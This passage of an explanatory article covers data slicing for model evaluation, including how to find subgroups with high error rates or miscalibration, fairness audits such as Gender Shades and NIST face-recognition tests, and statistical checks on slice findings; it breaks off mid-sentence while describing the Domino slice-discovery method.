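# Using data slicing to find biases and errors in model predictions and to calibrate models

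## What is a data slice, and what can an average hide?

Data slicing means measuring a machine-learning model's performance on parts of a dataset as well as on the whole. A data slice, or slice, is a subset of the data whose members share a feature that people can describe, such as night-time photographs, patients over 80, or exam questions on trigonometry. Statisticians and medical researchers often call this a "subgroup". Developers and auditors compare slices to learn where a model makes most of its mistakes, whether those mistakes affect particular people, and where its stated probabilities are too high or too low. They use the results to fix the model, for example by adjusting its probabilities or retraining it on different data.

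### Slices and error rates

In a table of data, a slice can be an exact filter. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) define a slice as a combination of conditions on recorded attributes, such as country = Germany and gender = male. They prefer combinations with few conditions because people can read them. Image and free-text datasets often don't record the attribute that matters. In an example from Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, photographs of vintage cars form a slice of an image collection even if nobody has noted the age of the cars. Finding such a slice requires slice discovery, an automatic search for groups of failures that no recorded attribute identifies.

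An error rate is the share of cases that a model gets wrong, so a model that misreads 3 out of 50 photographs has an error rate of 6%. The error rate on a whole dataset is the average of the rates on its slices, weighted by slice size, so a small slice can have a high error rate without raising the overall rate much.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 4% on 9,500 of 10,000 cases, which makes 380 errors. The other 500 cases form a slice with an error rate of 40%, which makes 200 errors. The total is 580 errors, or 5.8%, and the slice accounts for 34% of them with 5% of the cases. Someone who saw only the total would expect the model to be right about 94 times in 100, but on the slice it is right 60 times in 100.

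The same weighting can make a harmful update look like an improvement. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate on the other 9,500 cases from 4% to 3% but raises it on the slice from 40% to 55%. The model now makes 285 errors outside the slice and 275 within it, so the overall error rate falls from 5.8% to 5.6% even though the model gets most of the slice wrong. To detect this, Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the old model's loss from the new model's and searching for slices where the difference is positive.

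In their example, a model used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They scored it by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the true answer. Guessing 0.5 every time gives a log loss of 0.693. The model averaged 0.35 over 30,000 people but 0.56 over the roughly 400 with a doctorate, which is closer to the score for guessing than to the model's overall average. The loss rose with education, from 0.33 for people whose schooling ended at high school to 0.44 for those with a bachelor's degree and 0.49 for those with a master's.

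Much newer systems are just as uneven. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% within three tries. It solved 83.4% of the fine-grained discrimination questions and 27.5% of the counting questions. Two other categories, reading text and structured visual perception, make up 70.9% of the questions, so the overall score mostly reflects them. The researchers had also removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers every score, perhaps more in some categories than in others. The gap between counting and the rest is therefore only a rough guide to what a user would experience.

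### Predicted probabilities and calibration

Many models give a predicted probability, or score, along with an answer. When the outcome is either positive or negative, the score is the model's estimate of the probability that it is positive, for instance that a patient has a disease. A threshold turns the score into a decision, so with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.7 becomes a yes. When a question has many possible answers, the score is usually the model's confidence that its chosen answer is right.

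A model is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often its predictions are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) writes the condition for confidence scores as P(answer correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p*, so 80 of 100 answers at confidence 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often.

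A reliability diagram makes the comparison visible. It groups predictions into bins by score and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average score there. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, supplies the points for one such diagram. They describe Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the audit's "clean" condition, as opposed to one with buried evidence:

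| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| 80–89 | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| 60–79 | 5 | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| 0–59 | 1 | 40.0% | 100% |

The top bin is almost on the diagonal, and the next is 21 points below it. The last two bins contain only six answers in total, so we can conclude very little from them.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the gap in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

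$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\bigr|$$

The ECE for the table above is about 0.045. All 123 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell in the top bin. Their average confidence was 98.5% and 82.9% were correct, so the model's ECE is 0.156.

A model with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. Pavlovic describes a classifier that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. Its ECE is zero even though it cannot tell cats from toads. ECE also depends on the number of bins. In Pavlovic's example of nine predictions, it is 0.104 with five bins and about 0.18 with ten.

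For work on slices, the more serious limitation is that ECE groups cases by score alone. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to every case in two slices of 1,000 cases each. In the first slice 800 cases are positive, and in the second 600 are. Together, 1,400 of the 2,000 cases are positive, which matches the score of 0.7, so the overall ECE is zero even though the score is 0.1 too low on the first slice and 0.1 too high on the second.

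*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates the problem with these same rates. It uses the term grouping loss for the loss that arises when cases with different true probabilities share a score. A score of 0.7 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21, while scores of 0.8 and 0.6 for the two slices would give 0.20. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 gap between the shared score and each slice's true rate. A correction that uses only the score can't remove this loss, because it gives both slices the same new score. The gaps can be much wider than 0.1. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a calibrated cancer score of 0.6 covers one group in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do.

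How often errors cancel like this depends on the data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers and found substantial grouping loss in most of them on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of familiar objects. They found little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) examined 48 pairings of a language model with a dataset. In 18 of them, calibration error on the worst slice was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that slice held 41% of the test examples on average. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a single predictor of whether an AI agent would complete its task. The predictor's overall calibration gaps were 0.017 for predicted success and 0.042 for predicted failure,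 compared with 0.105 to 0.142 in three subsets.

### More errors, one-sided errors and misplaced confidence

Researchers use "bias" for almost any difference in performance between groups, but the word is more useful for errors that mostly go in one direction, such as too many false positives (a yes where the truth is no) or too many false negatives (a no where the truth is yes). A slice with biased errors in this sense may have no more errors than other slices, and its scores may be perfectly calibrated. Each invented pair below contains two slices of 1,000 cases that differ in only one respect, with a decision threshold of 0.5.

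| What differs | One slice | The other slice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | Scores of 0.6 and 0.4, half each, all calibrated: 200 false positives, 200 false negatives | Scores of 0.96 and 0.04, half each, all calibrated: 20 false positives, 20 false negatives |
| Direction of errors | Score of 0.2 for all, calibrated: 200 false negatives | Score of 0.8 for all, calibrated: 200 false positives |
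| Confidence | Scores of 0.99 and 0.01, half each, right 90% of the time: 50 false positives, 50 false negatives | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, half each, right 90% of the time: 50 false positives, 50 false negatives |

The pair of slices that differs in the number of errors has the same error rates as the 10,000-case example, 40% and 4%. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 correctly indicate that the cases are hard, so adjusting the probabilities would not remove any errors. In the pair that differs only in confidence, every decision is the same on both slices. The harm occurs later, when someone skips a second look at a case because its score is 0.99.

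Real slices rarely differ so clearly, and part of the work is identifying which kind of difference is present. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, tested a classifier of skin lesions and found that its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients. The differences seemed to follow the base rate, the share of cases in a slice with a positive outcome. They found no significant difference in AUROC, a measure of how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. They also tested a chest X-ray model, which wrongly labeled sick patients "no finding" more often in some racial groups than in others, again without a significant difference in AUROC. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using the same threshold for every group produced a different balance of errors in each. Their test set had 1,757 images, so they could have missed smaller differences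 in ranking.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, asked whether such errors were one-sided or just more numerous. If a model were only less accurate on a slice, both false all-clears and false alarms should be more common there. In the largest of their three source datasets, female, Black, Hispanic and young patients, and those on Medicaid, were more likely to receive a false all-clear. False alarms were less common in the groups where false all-clears were more common. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found the same inverse pattern in a newer model that matched radiologists at detecting several conditions. On 666 images that radiologists had also read, the gaps between groups were wider for the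 model than for the radiologists.

Better calibration does not always remove this kind of bias. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both were right. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) recounts the dispute and proves that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates is not specific to COMPAS.

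When two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, a model calibrated within each group will give the positive cases, the negative cases or both a higher average score in one group than in the other. To see why, let *b* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its positive cases and *y* the average score of its negative cases. If the scores are calibrated within the group, their overall average equals the base rate, so *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* = *b*. Rearranged, this gives *y*/(1 − *x*) = *b*/(1 − *b*). Two groups with the same *x* and the same *y* must therefore have the same *b*, unless prediction is perfect, in which case *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

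### From finding a slice to testing the model again

The steps in working with slices are to find a slice, confirm it, explain it, correct the probabilities or retrain the model, and then test the whole model again.

Small slices can look bad by chance, so a high error rate needs to be confirmed. If the true error rate is 4%, about a third of ten-case slices will contain at least one error and so show an error rate of 10% or more. Searching many slices makes false alarms more likely. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. *What Is Wrong with My Model? (2024)* compares each slice with the full dataset using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference that large arising by chance. Chung and colleagues also require the difference to be large enough to matter, and Sutariya and Petersen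 use a stricter test as the number of slices grows. The safest check uses held-out data, meaning labelled cases that were not used in training or in the search.

Calibration needs extra care because ECE and similar measures ignore the sign of each gap between predicted and observed rates, so random gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, measured this effect with a model that predicts death after a heart attack. Its average calibration error was 13.0 per thousand on samples of 500 patients and 4.4 on 32,000 patients. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown about 12.0 on samples of 500. An auditor who uses such a measure to compare a small minority with a large majority can mistake an effect of sample size for unfairness.

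The right remedy for a confirmed failure depends on its cause. Stanford AI Lab describes some models for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays that relied on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. The models often missed the condition in patients without a drain, the ones who still needed a diagnosis. Fixing a spurious correlation like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, calls for different training data or a different training method. A much smaller fix can be enough for two slices that share a score of 0.7. Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities without retraining it, could move one slice to 0.8 and the other to 0.6. Multicalibration aims to do this for many overlapping slices at once. Sometimes the right response is to restrict the model's use. For example, Stanford AI Lab advises against installing a diagnostic model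 in a children's hospital if it does badly on younger patients.

The final test has to cover every case, including those the model already handled well. Suppose retraining cuts the error rate on the slice of 500 cases from 40% to 20%, which prevents 100 errors. If the error rate on the other 9,500 cases rises from 4% to 5.2%, that adds 114 errors, so the model makes 14 more errors overall than it did before.

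## How are failing slices found from recorded attributes?

When each example has recorded attributes such as age, sex or camera type, auditors can choose a few slices in advance and measure the model on each one. They can also have a program search combinations of attributes for slices with unusually high error. Results from slices chosen in advance are easier to trust, but they show only the failures someone thought to look for. A search can find failures nobody expected, along with many that are due to chance.

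### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of slices chosen in advance is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted error rates by gender, by skin type and by each combination of the two, but existing test sets could not provide them. For example, IJB-A, a US government benchmark, contained 500 people, of whom only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

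Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and they counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Darker women made up 21.3% of the new set. The error rates below are percentages of each slice.

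| Slice | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces and 4.7% on lighter ones, but an auditor who compared only skin types would miss that it did better on darker men than on any other crossed slice. Adding the separate effects of gender and skin type also greatly underestimates the error rate for darker women. The error rate was 5.2 points higher for lighter women than for lighter men, and 0.1 points lower for darker men than for lighter men. Adding both differences to the 0.8% rate for lighter men gives 5.9%, while the actual rate for darker women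 was 34.5%. Across the three programs, darker women accounted for between 61.0% and 72.4% of all errors.

Differences between the countries' photographs can't explain the whole gap. Photographs from some African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting, but Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, whose photographs were more consistent. In that subset, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. This doesn't establish what explains the gap.

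All three companies released new versions within about seven months. In a second audit in August 2018, on the same photographs, the error rate on darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The second audit added Amazon and Kairos, which had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker women and made no errors on lighter men.

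Some of the improvement may be specific to these faces, because the original paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the test set. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, but it counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, which excludes many of the cases that make the slice difficult.

### Official tests of face recognition

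Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms for NIST, the US standards agency. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces.

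NIST still runs these comparisons. In *FRTE Demographics*, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then computes the rate for pairs of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 slices, and a table updated in March 2025 gives each algorithm's lowest rate, highest rate and the ratio between them. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the leading algorithms had changed in the results NIST published in September 2025, but the gaps between groups remained.

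The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives more detailed figures for the software that British police use to search faces in the Police National Database. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody images. When a volunteer's own picture was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches with that picture removed, so any match above the threshold was a false positive.

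| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

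As in *Gender Shades*, the crossed slices show a difference in error rates that single attributes hide. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people overall was 5.5%, which averages 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The threshold also determines which failures an auditor can see. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found the correct person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers.

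The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of a different product, which scans crowds. The same volunteers walked past police cameras about ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system raised seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks. The alerts involved three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The group averages imply that the woman triggered five of the seven.

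The laboratory classed the system as equitable at that threshold because it found no statistically significant difference between groups. That conclusion is weak, because three people are too few to reveal a gap of any ordinary size. At a threshold of 50, ten people had false alerts. The rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers, and the difference between groups was significant. If "not significant" is treated as "equitable", a system is more likely to pass a smaller test. The same problem affects a claim by the British interior ministry, the Home Office. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it has bought a replacement for the database software with "no statistically significant" bias. Interpreting that claim requires knowing how large a gap the test could have detected.

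### Searching combinations of attributes

*Gender Shades* had two attributes with two values each, which gives eight slices. A table with 20 attributes and five values for each has 100 slices defined by one condition, 4,750 defined by two, 142,500 defined by three and more than 3 million defined by four. With any number of conditions, there are about 3.7 quadrillion. Slices also shrink as conditions are added. If 10,000 cases are spread evenly, a slice with three conditions contains 80 and a slice with four contains 16.

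Search programs don't have to check every possible slice, because adding a condition to a slice can only remove cases. If "women over 80" has too few cases to be worth reporting, so does "women over 80 in Wales", and the program can skip every slice within "women over 80". The programs differ mainly in how they score the slices that remain.

Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues introduced, starts with single conditions and adds more one at a time. It measures how far the average loss in a slice, *m*₁, exceeds the average loss in the rest of the data, *m*₀, relative to how much the losses vary:

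$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(m_1 - m_0)}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_0^2}}$$

Here *s*₁² and *s*₀² are the variances of the losses in the two parts. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, the effect size is 0.97 for the slice of 500 cases in the earlier example, where the error rate is 40% against 4% elsewhere. Effect sizes above 0.8 are commonly considered large.

When a slice passes both a threshold for effect size and a significance test, Slice Finder reports it and does not divide it further. This keeps the descriptions short, but a broad slice can contain a worse one that goes unreported. For Face++, women as a whole have an effect size of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, Slice Finder would report women as one slice, but not that darker-skinned women accounted for most of the errors.

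SliceLine, which Svetlana Sagadeeva and Matthias Boehm introduced in 2021, scores slices by weighing their excess error against their size. For a slice *S* of a dataset with *n* cases, the score is

$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{e_S}{e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

where *e*<sub>S</sub> is the average error in the slice, *e* is the average error in the whole dataset and |*S*| is the number of cases in the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalizes a small slice. The user chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the balance. The whole dataset always scores zero, so a positive score means that the excess error outweighs the penalty for size.

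In the running example, *n* is 10,000 and the overall error rate is 5.8%. The slice has 500 cases and an error rate of 40%, so its error is 6.90 times the average and the dataset is 20 times its size. With α = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 5.90 − 0.05 × 19 = 4.65. Two invented alternatives show what the score prefers:

| Slice | Cases | Error rate | Score at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original slice | 500 | 40% | 4.65 |
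| A broader slice: the same 500 cases and 1,500 ordinary ones | 2,000 | 13% | 0.98 |
| A narrower slice inside the original | 50 | 60% | −1.07 |

SliceLine would rank the original slice above both. But the result depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5 the original slice scores −6.55, and its score is positive only when α is above about 0.76. An auditor who gets an empty list should try other values of α before concluding that the model has no failing slices.

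The formula also lets SliceLine discard a slice without examining the smaller slices inside it, because they can't contain more errors than it does. In the running example with α = 0.95, a slice of any size needs more than 30 of the 580 errors to get a positive score. If "night-time photographs" contains only 25 errors, SliceLine can drop it and every combination that includes it. SliceLine still finds the top-scoring slices because it drops only those that could not have made the list.

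DivExplorer, which Eliana Pastor, Luca de Alfaro and Elena Baralis also introduced in 2021, examines every slice above a minimum size, such as 1% of the data. It computes each slice's divergence, which is the slice's rate minus the rate in the whole dataset. The rate can be the overall error rate, the false positive rate or the false negative rate, so DivExplorer can find one-sided errors as well as frequent ones. The 500-case slice has a divergence of 34.2 percentage points. DivExplorer keeps slices with low divergence because the model can fail badly on a combination of conditions even when each condition looks harmless alone.

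An exhaustive list of slices is long and repetitive, so DivExplorer can hide a slice whose extra condition barely changes the divergence. It can also divide a slice's divergence among its conditions by averaging what each condition adds over every possible order. For example, IBM's results in *Gender Shades* had a divergence of 8.2 points for women, 10.3 for darker faces and 22.6 for darker women. Being a woman adds 8.2 points if added first and 12.3 if added second, an average of 10.25. Darker skin adds 10.3 if added first and 14.4 if added second, an average of 12.35. The two averages sum to 22.6. They describe where the errors are but don't show that either attribute caused them.

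These programs need numerical attributes to be divided into bands, and the choice of bands can hide a slice. If a model fails on people aged 45 to 55, bands of 40–49 and 50–59 will split the failure and dilute it. DiffSub, the method in *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026), adjusts the ranges during the search. It looks for slices where two populations, such as men and women, have different outcomes, or where two models have different errors. It maximizes the score *G* × *E* − λ*C*, where *E* measures how far the outcomes of the two populations differ within the slice and *G* measures the slice's size. In the simplest version, *G* is the geometric mean of the shares of the two populations that fall in the slice, so a slice containing 10% of one and 40% of the other has a *G* of 20%.

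*C* is a penalty for slices in which the outcome still depends on other attributes, and λ sets its weight. Suppose men and women in a slice have different rates of heart disease mainly because the men are older. The difference *E* would be large, but so would *C*, and the program would search for a slice where age mattered less. Slice Finder, SliceLine and DivExplorer have no equivalent of this penalty, so the errors in a slice they report for one attribute may be due to another.

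A search for miscalibrated slices needs a score that accounts for noise, because small slices look miscalibrated even when the model is perfect. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) generate slices by choosing an attribute at random, splitting the data at the median of its distinct values, keeping one side, and repeating until about ten cases remain. In each slice, they sort the cases by predicted probability and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction. The slice's calibration gap, which requires no binning, is the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total, divided by the number of cases.

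They then divide each gap by the noise expected in a slice of that size and report the slice with the largest result. The earlier slice had 1,000 cases, all with a score of 0.7, and 80% were positive. Its gap is about 0.1 and its noise is 0.0145, so the gap is 6.9 times the noise. With only 50 such cases, the noise is 0.065 and the gap is only 1.5 times the noise, roughly what a perfectly calibrated model would show on average.

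### How chance produces failing slices

The same arithmetic applies to error rates. In a slice of 50 cases with a true error rate of 10%, the expected number of errors is 5 and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 2.1. If the model makes 9 errors, the observed error rate is 18%, nearly twice the true rate. Yet 9 is only 1.9 standard deviations above 5, and about 6% of such slices will have 9 or more errors.

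An auditor who had chosen this slice in advance might reasonably ignore a 6% chance, but in a search, chances like this occur repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 slices all have the same true error rate as the whole dataset, and an auditor tests each one at the 5% level. The tests will falsely flag about 50 of them. In real searches, false alarms also come in clusters, because many slices overlap. If a few hard cases happen to involve older men in one region, the program may report "older men", "men in that region" and "older people in that region" as separate findings.

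Chance distorts the error rates of small slices most, and it can make them look perfect as well as bad. If the true error rate is 10%, a slice of ten cases has a 35% chance of showing no errors. Ranking slices by error rate alone therefore tends to put tiny ones at both the top and the bottom. Minimum sizes and SliceLine's penalty reduce this problem, but neither shows whether a particular gap in error rate is real.

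### Checking a suspected slice

A sensible first step is to put a confidence interval around the slice's error rate. For 9 errors in 50 cases, a 95% interval runs from about 10% to 31%, so the data are consistent with both no problem and a serious one. For the running example's 200 errors in 500 cases, it runs from about 36% to 44%. An interval is just as useful when a slice has no errors. Microsoft's program made no errors on the 27 lighter-skinned women in the South African photographs, but a program with a true error rate of 10% would also get all 27 right about 6% of the time.

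The interval has to reflect the number of independent cases. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test, the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives an interval from about 5% to 15%. Treating every photograph as independent would roughly halve the standard error, but the test used several photographs of each of 60 women, and a face that resembles someone in the database in one photograph probably does so in the next. Similar caution applies to repeated visits by one patient or several questions about one document.

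The next step is to correct for the number of tests. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 1,000 slices, a slice is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.00005. A slice of 50 cases compared with a known error rate of 10% would need at least 16 errors, an error rate of 32%. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real failures. For example, a 50-case slice with a true error rate of 25% would reach 16 errors only about one time in six.

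The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, usually to 5%. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position *k*, that is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The auditor then flags the slice with that p-value and every slice before it. The limit is guaranteed if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, which is plausible but not certain for many overlapping slices.

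The laboratory judged a correction unnecessary in its 2025 report, so the report makes a useful test case. Its two main tables contain 12 comparisons between groups, six for finding the correct person and six for false positives, which gives a Bonferroni limit of 0.0042. The differences between ethnic groups on both measures remain significant, as does the false positive gap between Black women and Black men, all with p-values below 0.001. The difference in false positives between age groups, at 0.005, just misses the limit but would remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. The overall difference between women and men, at 0.025, is not significant under either method. The most serious finding is therefore secure, but the broader claim about women is less certain, and among Asian volunteers women had fewer false positives than men.

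The count of tests must include every slice that the search could have reported. An auditor who examines 5,000 slices and then tests the worst ten must correct for 5,000 tests. Slice Finder's total isn't known in advance, so it uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms, deducts from it for each test and adds to it after each finding. SliceLine ranks slices without a significance test. Some newer tools, including EvalTree, which looks for weaknesses in language models, test slices but do not correct for the number of tests.

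Testing on a fresh sample is a cleaner solution because it works even if nobody knows how many slices the original search considered. The auditor searches one part of the data, lists the ten most suspicious slices and tests only those on held-out data. A Bonferroni correction then covers only ten tests, so 12 errors in 50 new cases are enough for statistical significance, instead of 16. However, the search and the check each get only part of the data, so a slice with 50 cases in total may have too few for either. The new sample should also contain new people, because new photographs of the same 60 women would mostly repeat whatever was unusual about their faces.

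When slices are too small to judge separately, an auditor can improve each slice's estimated error rate by using data from the others. Suppose the average error rate across many 50-case slices is 10%. Chance alone would make their observed rates vary with a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points, or a variance of about 18. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 36, so chance explains half of it and true differences between slices explain the rest. The best simple estimate for each slice is then halfway between its observed rate and the average, so a slice with an observed rate of 18% gets an estimate of 14%. If chance explained all the variation, every estimate would be 10%.

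Shrinkage moves each slice's estimated error rate towards the overall rate, and moves larger slices less because their data are more reliable. It gives better estimates on average, but it can understate how unusual a small slice is. A more elaborate version moves a slice that combines attributes, such as darker women, towards the error rate that its separate attributes predict. For Face++, that prediction would have been 5.9%, far below the 34.5% that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. Their test set had about 271 darker women, enough for the data to outweigh the prediction. With only the 22 in the IJB-A benchmark, the prediction could have hidden much of the failure.

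### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

A slice usually tops a list partly because the model is weak there and partly because the sample was unlucky. Its error rate usually falls on a new sample because the bad luck generally doesn't recur, though the weakness remains. In the example of 1,000 slices with 50 cases each, suppose the slices are independent and all have a true error rate of 10%. The worst slice will typically have about 13 errors, an apparent error rate of 26%, and will almost always have at least 12. On 50 new cases from that slice, the expected number is 5.

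The exaggeration is smaller, but still present, when some slices really are worse than others. In the shrinkage example, where half the variation was real, an observed rate of 26% becomes an estimate of 18%. Measuring the top slice again on a fresh sample removes this exaggeration. A confidence interval from the original sample doesn't, because it accounts for chance in one slice but not for the choice of that slice from 1,000. Buolamwini and Gebru's figures need much less adjustment because they chose a handful of slices in advance and found similar results with three programs.

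Ratios between the worst and best slices exaggerate even more, because chance raises the highest error rate and lowers the lowest. At the overall false match rate that NIST uses, a million comparisons produce only 30 false matches, so each of its 50 slices needs a very large number of comparisons before a ratio is reliable. NIST also publishes steadier measures. For example, it compares East Africa with Eastern Europe by averaging ten ratios, one for each combination of age group and sex.

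The same effect can make a useless repair look successful. Suppose a team finds a slice with an error rate of 26%, retrains the model and measures 18% on new data. If the old model's true error rate on the slice was 18% all along, retraining achieved nothing. The team can check by running the old model on the new data. If its error rate there is also about 18%, the apparent improvement came from how the team chose the slice.

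## How are failing slices found when no attribute records them?

No filter can pick out "giraffes half hidden by trees" if the only label on each photograph is "giraffe", so slice discovery methods search the images themselves for such groups. They usually return sets of examples instead of filter conditions, and a person or another program then has to work out what the examples have in common.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task by two requirements. The model's average loss must be higher in the slice than in the whole population by a set margin, and the slice should be as coherent as possible. Coherence is the degree to which the members share one feature that a person can name. A random handful of a model's mistakes easily meets the first requirement but usually fails the second. The search also needs labelled data from outside the training set, because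 modern networks get nearly all their training examples right.

### Embedding, clustering and describing

Most methods have three steps. First, a neural network turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. Second, a clustering program groups examples that have similar embeddings and similar model errors. Third, a person or a program describes each cluster in words.

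Early methods differ mainly in the second step. Spotlight (Greg d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) searches for the region of the embedding space with the highest average loss. GEORGE (Nimit Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) compresses the embeddings, then clusters each class separately. PlaneSpot (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*) compresses each embedding to two numbers and adds the model's confidence as a third. It ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a cluster with 20 errors in 40 images (a score of 10) ranks above one with 9 errors in 10 images (8.1).

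### Domino, step by step

Later papers usually compare their methods with *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which is built on embeddings that images and text share. For photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP places a photograph close to phrases that describe it, so photographs that people would describe differently tend to lie far apart.

For the clustering step, Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example belongs to one of 25 hidden groups. Each group has a typical location in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program adjusts the groups to maximize

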